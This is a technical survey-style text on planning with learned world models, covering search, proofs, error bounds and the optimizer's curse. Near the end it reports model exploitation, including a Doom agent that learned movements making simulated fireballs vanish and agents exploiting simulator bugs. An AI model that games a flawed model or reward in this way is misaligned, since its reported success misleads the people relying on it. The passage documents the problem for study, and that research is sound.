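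For planning, the set only needs to contain every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. An optimal policy in such a model is also optimal in the environment. Leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner may choose a worse one. Overvaluing a policy is more dangerous for an agent that could fall into a trap, because the planner will choose a disastrous policy if the model overvalues it enough.

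Even a four-by-four grid with four actions has 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. But MuZero's value targets come from games it played using its own search, so training directly tests the model only on the kinds of policy MuZero has followed. Researchers have since examined how well the model's predictions hold for other policies.

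### How much the search helped in 2019

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how the trained MuZero's playing strength changed with search time. In Go, they trained it with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, then found that it kept getting stronger as they raised this to 10 seconds. It matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator of the game. A learned model could therefore support searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

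On Atari, by contrast, MuZero's average score rose only slightly as simulated trials per move increased to about 100, twice the number used in training, and then levelled off. It already played well with a single trial, which amounts to following the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go, but they did not test this. Alternatively, search may have had less to add because the prior had already learned most of what it could find. These results come from one design tested in 2019, so they do not show where the limit is for current models.

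### Planning towards a picture

MuZero needs rewards and a game it can play millions of times, while a newer group of planners learns from recordings and takes its goal from a picture. One of these, LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues presented in March 2026, learns from recordings that contain images and actions but no rewards. Its encoder turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers, and its predictor uses the current embedding and an action to predict the next embedding.

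Training compares each predicted embedding with the embedding of the image that actually came next, so observations are again a training target, though only in encoded form. With this comparison alone, the encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every image the same embedding. A second training term prevents this by spreading the embeddings out in a bell-shaped distribution.

To plan, LeWorldModel encodes the current image and a picture of the goal, and looks for actions that bring the predicted embedding close to that of the goal. The score of a plan is the squared distance between the two after the last step, and lower is better. Actions such as the movement of an arm are continuous quantities, so the planner cannot try each one in turn as a game-playing program can. It uses the cross-entropy method instead:

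1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve centered on zero.
2. Run each sequence through the predictor and compute its distance to the goal.
3. Keep the best 30 and move the bell curve to their average, with a width that matches their spread.
4. Repeat, and take the center of the final curve as the plan.

In Push-T, a test in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the planner repeats this 30 times, for a total of 9,000 simulated trials per plan. LeWorldModel finishes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier planner with much larger embeddings.

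The method may not find the best plan, and it gets harder to use as the number of action variables grows. Averaging the best sequences can also produce a bad plan. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on real robot arms. Researchers at Meta trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The arm always reached a target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts and did the same with a box in 65%, but when the task was just to grasp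 the box, it succeeded in only 25%.

The researchers helped the robot pick and place objects by supplying two pictures of intermediate stages as well as one of the final goal. They also tried several camera positions until one worked, and limited each movement to about 13 centimeters because larger ones were rare in the training data. Choosing one action took 16 seconds. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, it took 4 minutes even with a tenth as many samples, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task.

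### What the distance to the goal leaves out

*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that only the distance between embeddings affects the ranking of plans. If a robot knocks over a vase on its way to the glass, the score doesn't change unless the fallen vase alters the final embedding. Even then, the vase is only one more difference from the goal picture, and a shadow in the wrong place might affect the score more.

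Newer planners keep the search and change other parts. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from embeddings of 327,680 numbers, which the ordinary distance weights equally, and trains a separate measure of closeness to the goal. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) changes how the embeddings are learned and applies the same planning method to robot control.

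All these planners choose a fixed sequence of actions, whereas AIXI's rule allows a different action after each possible observation. LeWorldModel also scores each sequence by a single predicted future. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) addresses this limitation for cases in which a bad outcome is permanent.

### Replanning after a few actions

Prediction errors build up over a long simulated trial, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. The usual remedy is model predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out some of the actions, observing the result and planning again. V-JEPA 2 takes one action between plans. LeWorldModel plans five steps ahead, with five actions in each step, and in its published tests it carried out all 25 actions before planning again.

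Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, measured how much replanning contributes. They tested DINO-WM and a related model on two navigation tasks, with 600 attempts across them and up to three rounds of planning per attempt. The number of attempts that had not reached the goal fell from 179 after the first round to 33 after the third. Replanning made much less difference on Push-T, where the related model's failures fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

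An agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze loses time but can drive back. The high success rates on such tasks therefore depend partly on real trials the agent can recover from and partly on the quality of the simulated ones.

The same experiments show that planning can fail because of the search rather than the world model. These models read actions in blocks of five, but the standard search draws all five independently, so they tend to cancel out. The average action in a block has a typical size of 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the Push-T training data. Yin and colleagues changed the search to draw one action and hold it for the whole block, keeping the world models, scoring and number of simulated trials the same. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 out of 1,188 attempts, so a better search could have avoided at least 55% of the original failures.

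### Training a policy on simulated experience

An agent can also do its simulated trials in advance. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning at the moment of decision from reinforcement learning, which improves a policy over many trials beforehand. If those trials take place in a world model, the agent can act on the finished policy without further simulation.

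*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces this approach to Dyna, a 1990 design. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its model and then learns from several simulated steps as if they were real. The Dreamer agents apply this idea with large neural networks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons, and that it did so within 100 million steps of real play.

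Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model. Each simulated trial started from a moment in the recordings, and training penalized large departures from the policy learned by imitation.

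The researchers then tested the policy in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction with robots in mind, because letting a half-trained policy control one is often unsafe and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. Dreamer 4 shows that a policy can improve on its human examples without such attempts, although the diamond result shows how much performance drops over a long task.

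A trained policy is fast, which matters in Minecraft, which advances 20 times a second. V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds to plan each action, which would be far too slow. But the policy acts without first simulating its current situation. A planner starts its trials from the latest observation, so it can reject an action that usually works but would fail here, if its model predicts the failure.

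## What does a trial in a model restore, and what does it leave out?

Search by trial needs a common starting point, failures that leave no lasting changes, and a correct test of success. A world model restores the first two, because the agent can begin every simulated trial from the same state and then discard it. It cannot provide a correct test of success, so the agent has only a prediction that a plan will succeed.

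The model restores only the agent's own estimate of its present situation, such as MuZero's hidden state. If the robot's glass has a crack that the camera cannot see, and the model does not allow for cracks, every simulated trial starts with an intact glass, and running more trials will not reveal the crack. Simulated trials also take time, which the agent cannot get back.

### An exact model, a learned model and no model

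*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) gives examples of search problems that differ in how the agent can check an answer. An agent looking for the shortest route through a set of towns can compute the length of any route exactly, so it can make all its trials internally. Engineers can often model the cost of producing a car well enough to compare designs. Predicting the properties of a new material requires a very accurate physical model, which may not exist or may be too hard to run. An agent looking for paintings that a particular person likes has to show that person each painting.

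Chess is like the route problem. A program that has the rules can compute the position after any sequence of moves, and if it finds a forced checkmate, it is certain to win. It usually cannot search to the end of the game, so it estimates the value of the positions where it stops. Those estimates may be wrong, but looking further ahead can correct them, because every simulated move has exactly the result it would have on the board.

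A learned model may predict the wrong result for a move, and a longer search will not correct the error. MuZero played Go as well with its learned model as it would have with an exact simulator, but only after a huge number of real games in which losing did no harm.

Without a model, the agent can find out whether a plan works only by carrying it out, so the test is correct but comes too late. Hutter notes that an agent learning chess from wins and losses alone gets no useful feedback until the game is over, and can use it only if there are more games. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes the extreme case of an agent whose goal is to maximize reward over its whole lifetime. Measuring the result of one policy would take that whole lifetime, so the agent could test only one program, and "afterwards life would be over".

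| | Exact simulator | Learned model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting point for every trial | Yes | Yes, but the agent may have misjudged its situation | Only if something resets the world |
| Failures leave no lasting changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct test of success | Yes, but a full check may take too long | No, only a prediction | Yes, but only after the fact |

### Selection and control

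*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and go on to another. Earlier tries do not change the value of later ones, and only the final choice matters. Universal search is an example. A control process follows one path, and each decision affects both the total result and the options that remain. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight to find its target. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, describes how a selection process could find the same target, using a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back.

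An agent acting in the world is a controller, but it can contain a selection process, which Demski considers the best known way to build a powerful controller. A chess program, for example, plays one game in which every move counts, and it compares many alternatives before each move. Such an agent does well as a selector if it finds the options with the highest value in its world model, but it does well as a controller if its actions succeed in the world. Demski writes that the search "can only do as well as its model can tell it".

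Demski is unsure exactly where to draw the line between selection and control. One difficult case is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown average payouts. Pulling one lever does not change the other machines, so every option stays open, as in selection. But the player has to accept the result of every pull, so Demski counts the problem as control. A real trial can cause a loss without closing off any options. A model spares the agent that loss too, but its main value to an agent that could fall into a trap is keeping the other options open.

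The distinction between selection and control also depends on how much an agent must give up to check an option. When it gives up very little, a search can try every option and return the best. As the loss from each check rises towards infinity, Demski argues, the search turns into pure control, because the agent has to get its one choice right without trying any. Traps move an agent towards this extreme, and a world model moves it away by reducing what the agent gives up with each check. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim (2019) likewise describes a continuum between selection and control.

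### Searching a map or the territory

Others distinguish between searching the territory, which means working on the things themselves, and searching a map, which means working on a record of them. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference rock. They can compare the rocks on a balance, or they can weigh each rock once, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search that. Both searches can use the same procedure.

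The spreadsheet takes more work at first, but the person can also use it to answer later questions, such as which rock is lightest. It also adds new sources of error, because the scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, or the person may pick up the wrong rock at the end. The balance avoids most of these problems because it needs no record.

Weighing does not damage a rock, so both methods are safe in this example. If the question were which of several glasses survives the longest fall, searching in the territory would break them. Searching a map would avoid this, but only if someone already had data on how glasses break.

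Critics of the distinction reply that a map is also a physical object, so the two searches may differ only in where the information is stored. They add that a mapmaker must choose what to record, and a list of the rocks' weights will not help someone find the most beautiful one. MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, values and policies, so it has the same limitation.

Another objection is that most real optimization alternates between using a model and interacting with the world. Someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park may follow a map on their phone to roughly the right place and then look around. MC-AIXI-CTW and V-JEPA 2 similarly observe the world after every real action and plan again. This corrects many errors, but only after a real action, so it cannot help if that action leads into a trap.

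### Proofs in place of trials

An agent can also judge a policy by proving something about it. AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on computation, works this way. It considers programs that output an action in each cycle together with a rating, which is an estimate of the program's own future reward. A program could output any number as its rating, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their ratings are never too high. The proof has to show that for every cycle k and every possible history,

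wₖ ≤ V(p, ξ)

Here wₖ is the rating that program p outputs in cycle k. V(p, ξ) is the expected future reward from following p, and ξ is the weighted mixture of environments that serves as AIXI's world model.

The designer sets a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per cycle and a maximum proof length L. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before acting, generate every string of L bits and keep those that prove the condition for some program.
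2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far. If a program does not finish within t steps, set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, observe the result and go back to step 3.

As Schmidhuber notes, almost all the work happens before the first action. If L is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, there are roughly 10^301 strings to check. After that, each cycle can take up to 2^l × t steps. Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof.

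The proof is relative to the mixture ξ, which may differ from the actual environment. Suppose that, given the history so far, ξ assigns a 99% probability to a bridge holding. Crossing brings a reward of 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses. A program that crosses can have a rating of up to 0.99, and the proof remains valid even if the bridge collapses. The proof rules out overestimates caused by miscalculating what the model implies, but not those caused by errors in the model.

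Experience does not fully close this gap. Hutter (2000) points out in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that ξ's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities only along the history that actually occurs.

The proofs also depend on a formal system, so AIXItl excludes a program with sound ratings if the system contains no proof that they are sound or if the proof is too long. It may also pass over a program that acts well but cannot compute a high rating in time. Because AIXItl can switch programs in any cycle, each program has to continue from a history that other programs helped to create. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually very difficult.

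Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the same idea to changes in an agent's own code. It starts with an ordinary learning program and a proof searcher, and rewrites its code only after proving that the change will bring more reward than keeping the current code. Its proofs use axioms about the computer, the rewards and the environment. If an axiom about the environment is false, a change the machine has proved useful may still do harm.

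### Screening plans with an imperfect model

How accurate a model has to be depends on how common good plans and traps are. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans. Ten succeed, 50 lead into traps, and the other 940 fail harmlessly, so the agent can try again. If it tries them in the world in random order, the search ends at the first success or trap. Ten of these 60 plans are successes, so the agent has a 1/6 chance of finding a success before it meets a trap.

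If the agent has a world model that passes 90% of the good plans, 2% of the traps and none of the harmless failures, then nine good plans and one trap pass. If the agent picks one of these ten at random, it has a 90% chance of succeeding.

Suppose instead that only one plan in a million succeeds, and 5% are still traps. The same model has a 90% chance of passing the good plan, but it also passes about 1,000 of the 50,000 traps. The agent now has about a 0.1% chance of picking the good plan.

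Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, use the general formula behind this result to study how drug companies screen possible medicines. Applied to plans, it is

odds after screening = odds before screening × (share of good plans passed / share of traps passed)

The odds are the number of good plans divided by the number of traps. The formula can leave out harmless failures because they do not affect whether the agent meets a success or a trap first. In both cases above, the model multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.02, or 45:

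| | 10 good plans in 1,000 | 1 good plan in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | 50 | 50,000 |
| Odds before screening | 1 to 5 | 1 to 50,000 |
| Odds after screening | 9 to 1 | 9 to 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 90% | about 0.1% |

To bring the chance back to 90% in the harder case, the model would have to let through only one trap in 500,000 instead of one in 50, which is 10,000 times fewer.

Universal search is designed for problems whose solutions are rare. With an exact test, an extra bit of program length only makes the search longer. With an imperfect model, it also halves the share of traps that the model can pass if the search is to stay as reliable, because the solution is half as common while traps are just as common. Faster computers can make up for the extra search time, but they do not make the model more accurate.

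Several models can screen out more traps than one, because their effects on the odds multiply if their errors are independent. Three models like the one above would raise the chance of success in the harder case to about 65%, and four would raise it to almost 99%. But the good plan would pass all four only 66% of the time. Models that learned from the same data are also likely to share errors, so each additional one would help less. Scannell and Bosley describe a similar problem in drug research, where an early test may predict the next test's result well but still predict poorly whether a drug will win approval.

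Scannell and Bosley measure a test's accuracy as the correlation between its results and the outcomes in patients. In their simulations, when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how many candidates a company can screen. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, although screening became much cheaper. They hypothesize that the tests may have become slightly less accurate on average.

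The 1,000-plan example assumes the agent picks at random from the plans that pass. A planner normally picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so a longer search can make errors more likely.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a plan that passes in the model but fails in the world, and a false rejection is a good plan that fails in the model. After a false rejection, the agent has usually lost only some computing time and can simulate another plan. A false acceptance leads the agent to try the plan in the world, where a trap may leave it with no further choices worth making.

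This difference can make a stricter model better even if it rejects many good plans. Suppose a second model passes 45% of good plans and 0.2% of traps. With ten good plans and 50 traps, an average of 4.5 good plans and 0.1 traps pass, so the agent's chance of success rises from 90% to about 98%. The risk that the model rejects all ten good plans is 0.3%.

When there is only one good plan, the stricter model rejects it 55% of the time. When it does, any plan that passes is a trap, and the agent would do better to stop searching. AIXItl is similarly strict. Its proofs prevent ratings from being too high but set no lower limit on them, so it may overlook good policies.

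A false rejection can cause irreversible harm. If a robot has to leave a burning building and rejects the only safe exit because its model wrongly predicts failure, it may be destroyed, just as it might be if it chose the wrong door. False rejections are also harder to discover than false acceptances. Acting on a false acceptance reveals the error if the agent can still observe the result, but a rejected plan is never tried.

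### The cost of thinking time

Levin's and Hutter's problems do not change while the search is running. In the AIXI framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment also waits for each action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside it. A real agent computes in the same world it acts in, and that world may change while it computes.

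Searching is partly a control problem because, as Demski points out, each evaluation uses processing power that the search cannot go back and use differently. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It doesn't have time to plan the best route, so it has to set off with a rough plan to get any food that night. Hutter's robot faces a harsher deadline because it will stop working permanently if it doesn't recharge its battery in time.

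More search can lower the chance of success even when it finds a better plan. Suppose a robot has a plan for catching a rolling glass that would work 80% of the time if it acted now. Ten more seconds of search would produce a plan that works 90% of the time, but the glass has a 2% chance of falling off the table each second. The chance that it is still on the table after ten seconds is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so searching first succeeds only about 74% of the time.

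Experiments with language-model agents show how large this effect can be. These agents reason in text and have no separate world model, but they also have to act in time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested them in three games that kept moving while they reasoned. It measured time by the tokens, or pieces of text, that an agent generated. If the agent produced no action in time, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

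An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 when it had 4,000. In Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing snake around obstacles, it crashed into a wall because the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, and the finished plan was for a position the snake had already left. An agent that always answered quickly avoided this problem, but its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 on harder levels. An agent that combined the two, using a fast process that could read the slower one's unfinished reasoning, scored 0.58 with 4,000 tokens per step.

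*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training could solve the problem. The researchers trained a small language model on Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. Agents trained in versions of the games that waited for them lost at least 97% of their reward when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. On familiar Snake tasks at the highest speed, such an agent earned a reward of 0.02, while one trained in a game that did not wait earned 0.55.

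The reward rose to 0.85 when the researchers also increased the speed gradually during training and let the agent take in new observations while it reasoned. The agent then no longer had to finish reasoning about a position that had already changed. Even at the highest speed, agents that had learned to reason under time limits did at least as well as one that acted without reasoning.

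## Why can searching harder in a flawed model give a worse plan?

Searching longer can give an agent a worse plan, even if it has unlimited time to think. Errors build up over the steps of a simulated trial, so a model that is nearly right about each step can be far wrong about the total reward. The planner also keeps the plan with the highest predicted reward, which is often one whose reward the model overestimates.

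### How small errors add up

The standard result on accumulating errors is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. It limits how much the value of a policy in the world model can differ from the value of the same policy in the environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its constants. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, a measure called total variation. The value error is then at most

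ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr measure the probability error on a scale twice as large, so their version has an extra 2 in the second denominator.

To derive the bound, let E be the largest value error from any state. Three things can contribute to it:

- The model may be wrong about the next reward by up to ε_R.
- It may shift a share ε of probability from the best next state to the worst. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so this adds at most γε/(1 − γ).
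- From the next state onwards, the value may be wrong by up to E again, which counts as γE after discounting.

Together these give E ≤ ε_R + γε/(1 − γ) + γE. Subtracting γE from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the model predicts rewards perfectly but has a 1% error in its next-state probabilities. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The lemma's bound on the error is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99, which is nearly as large as the highest possible value, so it guarantees very little.

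One reason the bound is loose is that it counts the same probability more than once. It adds another 1% at every step, as if the model could misplace all of the probability after 100 steps and still more after that. In fact, at least 0.99^100, or 37%, is still in the right place after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr keep track of this remaining share and obtain a bound of

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

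In the example, this gives about 49.7 instead of 99. With an error of 0.1% per step, the two bounds are close, at 9.0 and 9.9.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound, so no general bound based on these quantities can be lower. In one version, the model predicts that the agent will earn a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the environment, each step also has a 1% chance of moving the agent to a state with no reward and no exit. Because the model leaves out this trap, it gives the policy a value of 100 when the true value is about 50.3, which is the largest error the bound allows.

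Most errors do much less damage. A model that is always wrong about the color of the curtains has the largest possible ε but can still get every value right. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel on a navigation task with distant goals. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst planner. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not explain the result.

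The lemma concerns a single policy, but a planner chooses among many. The model's estimate may be E too low for the best policy and E too high for another, so the planner may choose a policy whose true value is up to 2E below the best.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a planner compares N plans that are all equally good. The model's score for each plan contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each score is right on average, but the highest of them is not:

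| Plans compared | Expected excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the chosen project tends to disappoint even if every estimate was unbiased. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans searched, N, roughly as s√(2 log N), so searching a million plans instead of 1,000 adds only about 1.6s.

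The excess is smaller when some plans are clearly better, because errors then change the outcome of fewer comparisons. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbors, the expected excess is 0.54s, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of two, the figures are 0.21s and 92%. The original paper had reported excesses of only 0.22s and 0.05s because of a mistake in the simulation.

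Errors that the plans share also reduce the excess. If the correlation between any two plans' errors is 0.75, the excess is half as large as with independent errors. An error common to all plans does not affect their ranking, but it can still matter if the agent can also choose to do nothing, because a model that overrates every plan equally may lead the agent to act when it should not.

A plan whose score is too high can still be a good choice. Suppose the true values of plans also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of ten plans then has an expected true value of about 1.1, and the best-scoring of 1,000 has about 2.3. On average, the winner's score is too high by these same amounts, but the longer search still finds a better plan.

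Longer search makes the plan worse when the model makes larger errors about bad plans than about good ones. Suppose the robot can carry its glass slowly, which is worth 1, and the model scores this correctly. Every way of throwing the glass is worth 0, but the robot has never thrown one, so the model's scores for throws vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The robot prefers a throw to carrying if the model scores it above 1, which happens for about one throw in 160. If the robot simulates ten throws, it has a 6% chance of choosing one over carrying. With 100 throws the chance is 46%, and with 1,000 it is 99.8%.

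Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moving unreliable estimates further. This would prevent the throw, but only if the robot can detect that its scores for throwing are unreliable. Rerunning the winning plan through the same model does not help, because the model will overrate it again. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed articles published in the journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 and found 53 that were open to this mistake because they evaluated a policy with a model that had been used to choose it.

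### Why a shorter horizon can help

Planning fewer steps ahead limits both problems. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that plan with a lower discount factor than the one used to judge their performance. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means looking about 100 steps ahead and 0.9 means about ten.

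When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. If the agent knows the rewards and there are no ties, a single policy is best, and errors in the model's predictions about later states cannot change which one. As γ rises, those predictions matter more, and more policies can be best under some model. Jiang and colleagues prove that this set of policies never shrinks as γ increases and eventually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, the set grows from one policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones.

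They also prove a bound on how much worse the agent does than an optimal one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is very likely to be at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

Here γ_eval is the discount factor used to judge the agent, γ is the one it plans with, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term comes from model error, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor 2/(1 − γ)² from 20,000 to 200.

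Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. The agents built their models from 5 to 50 short records of random behavior, and γ_eval was 0.99. The best γ for planning averaged no more than about 0.65, which means looking about three steps ahead. It rose as the agents got more data.

The same pattern appears in planners that use neural networks. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a trained planner on four control tasks and got the best results with horizons of 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual six steps, and planning took more than three times as long. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead sets the horizon for each state according to how much model error builds up around it.

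A short horizon is a serious drawback when an action can lead into a trap whose effects appear late. With γ at 0.65, a loss 20 steps away counts for less than 0.02% of its full size, compared with 82% at 0.99. At the lower γ, the agent may enter a trap that its model predicts correctly.

### The Doom experiment

Model exploitation occurs when a planner or learning algorithm favors behavior that looks good only because the model is wrong. In the best-known demonstration, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100.

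In "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model to predict what would come next, including whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
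|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scored 210. In early experiments, one agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form anyway, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. The controller could read the model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

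At temperature 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly any policy would have survived, so the controller had nothing to learn from, which explains its result more simply than exploitation does. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the agent had to find particular movements that caused the error. Raising the temperature made those movements less reliable. It also made the model harder than the game, which is why the best controller scored higher in the game than in training.

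*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of surprising AI behavior, alongside agents that exploited bugs in hand-written simulators, such as hide-and-seek players that learned to ride on top of boxes. A learned model gives an agent more errors to exploit, because the model can be wrong wherever its training data was sparse.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments measure predicted and real results at different stages of a search. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must reach a place shown in a picture. The planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. In each of 720 situations, the researchers stopped the search after different numbers of adjustments and carried out the resulting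 actions from exactly the same state.

The first ten adjustments reduced the real distance to the current goal from 25.3 to 23.0, but later ones brought no lasting improvement. The distance was 22.8 after 30 adjustments and 23.4 after 90. The later adjustments mainly widened the gap between the predicted and real distances, which grew from 8.6 to 16.7 over the whole search as the predicted distance fell from about 17 to about 7.

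An adjustment can reduce the predicted distance either by improving the plan or by making the model underestimate the distance more, and the planner cannot distinguish the two. The final plans were so distorted that the model could no longer rank them. Given eight of them, it picked the best 12.0% of the time, when chance would be 12.5%. Given eight action sequences from recorded behavior, it picked the best 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues also trained a network on recorded behavior to suggest plans for a given goal. Choosing among 100 of its suggestions, without adjusting them, reduced the real distance to 20.2, lower than the long search reached at any stage.

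More search helps when the model is accurate enough. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined failed plans on tasks with a known solution. If the model scores the known solution above every plan the search tried, the search has failed. Otherwise the scoring has failed, because a plan that does not work scores at least as high as the known solution.

On Push-T, the block-pushing test, most failures came from the search. Making the search four times larger raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with another world model, JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures came from scoring. In one, the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the door stopped halfway. The larger search found plans with better predicted results on 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM solved 43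 tasks instead of 45. JEPA-WM solved 34 instead of 27, an increase that could be due to chance.

The scoring rule itself was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images the simulator produced, it separated successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy fell to 0.54 when they applied it to DINO-WM's predictions of those images. They also made the models less accurate while keeping the Push-T tasks the same. Rounding the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor to six bits raised the share of failures due to scoring from 22% to 80%.

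These results are compatible with the finding by Yin and colleagues that a better search could avoid at least 55% of failures across Push-T and two navigation tests. They count a failure as a search error whenever another planner could have avoided it with the same model, which includes cases where the search led to plans the model overrates. They observed this directly with a planner that carries out its single best sample instead of an average of good ones. On Push-T, 35% of its planned movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the averaging planner, and their change to the search made that planner less successful.

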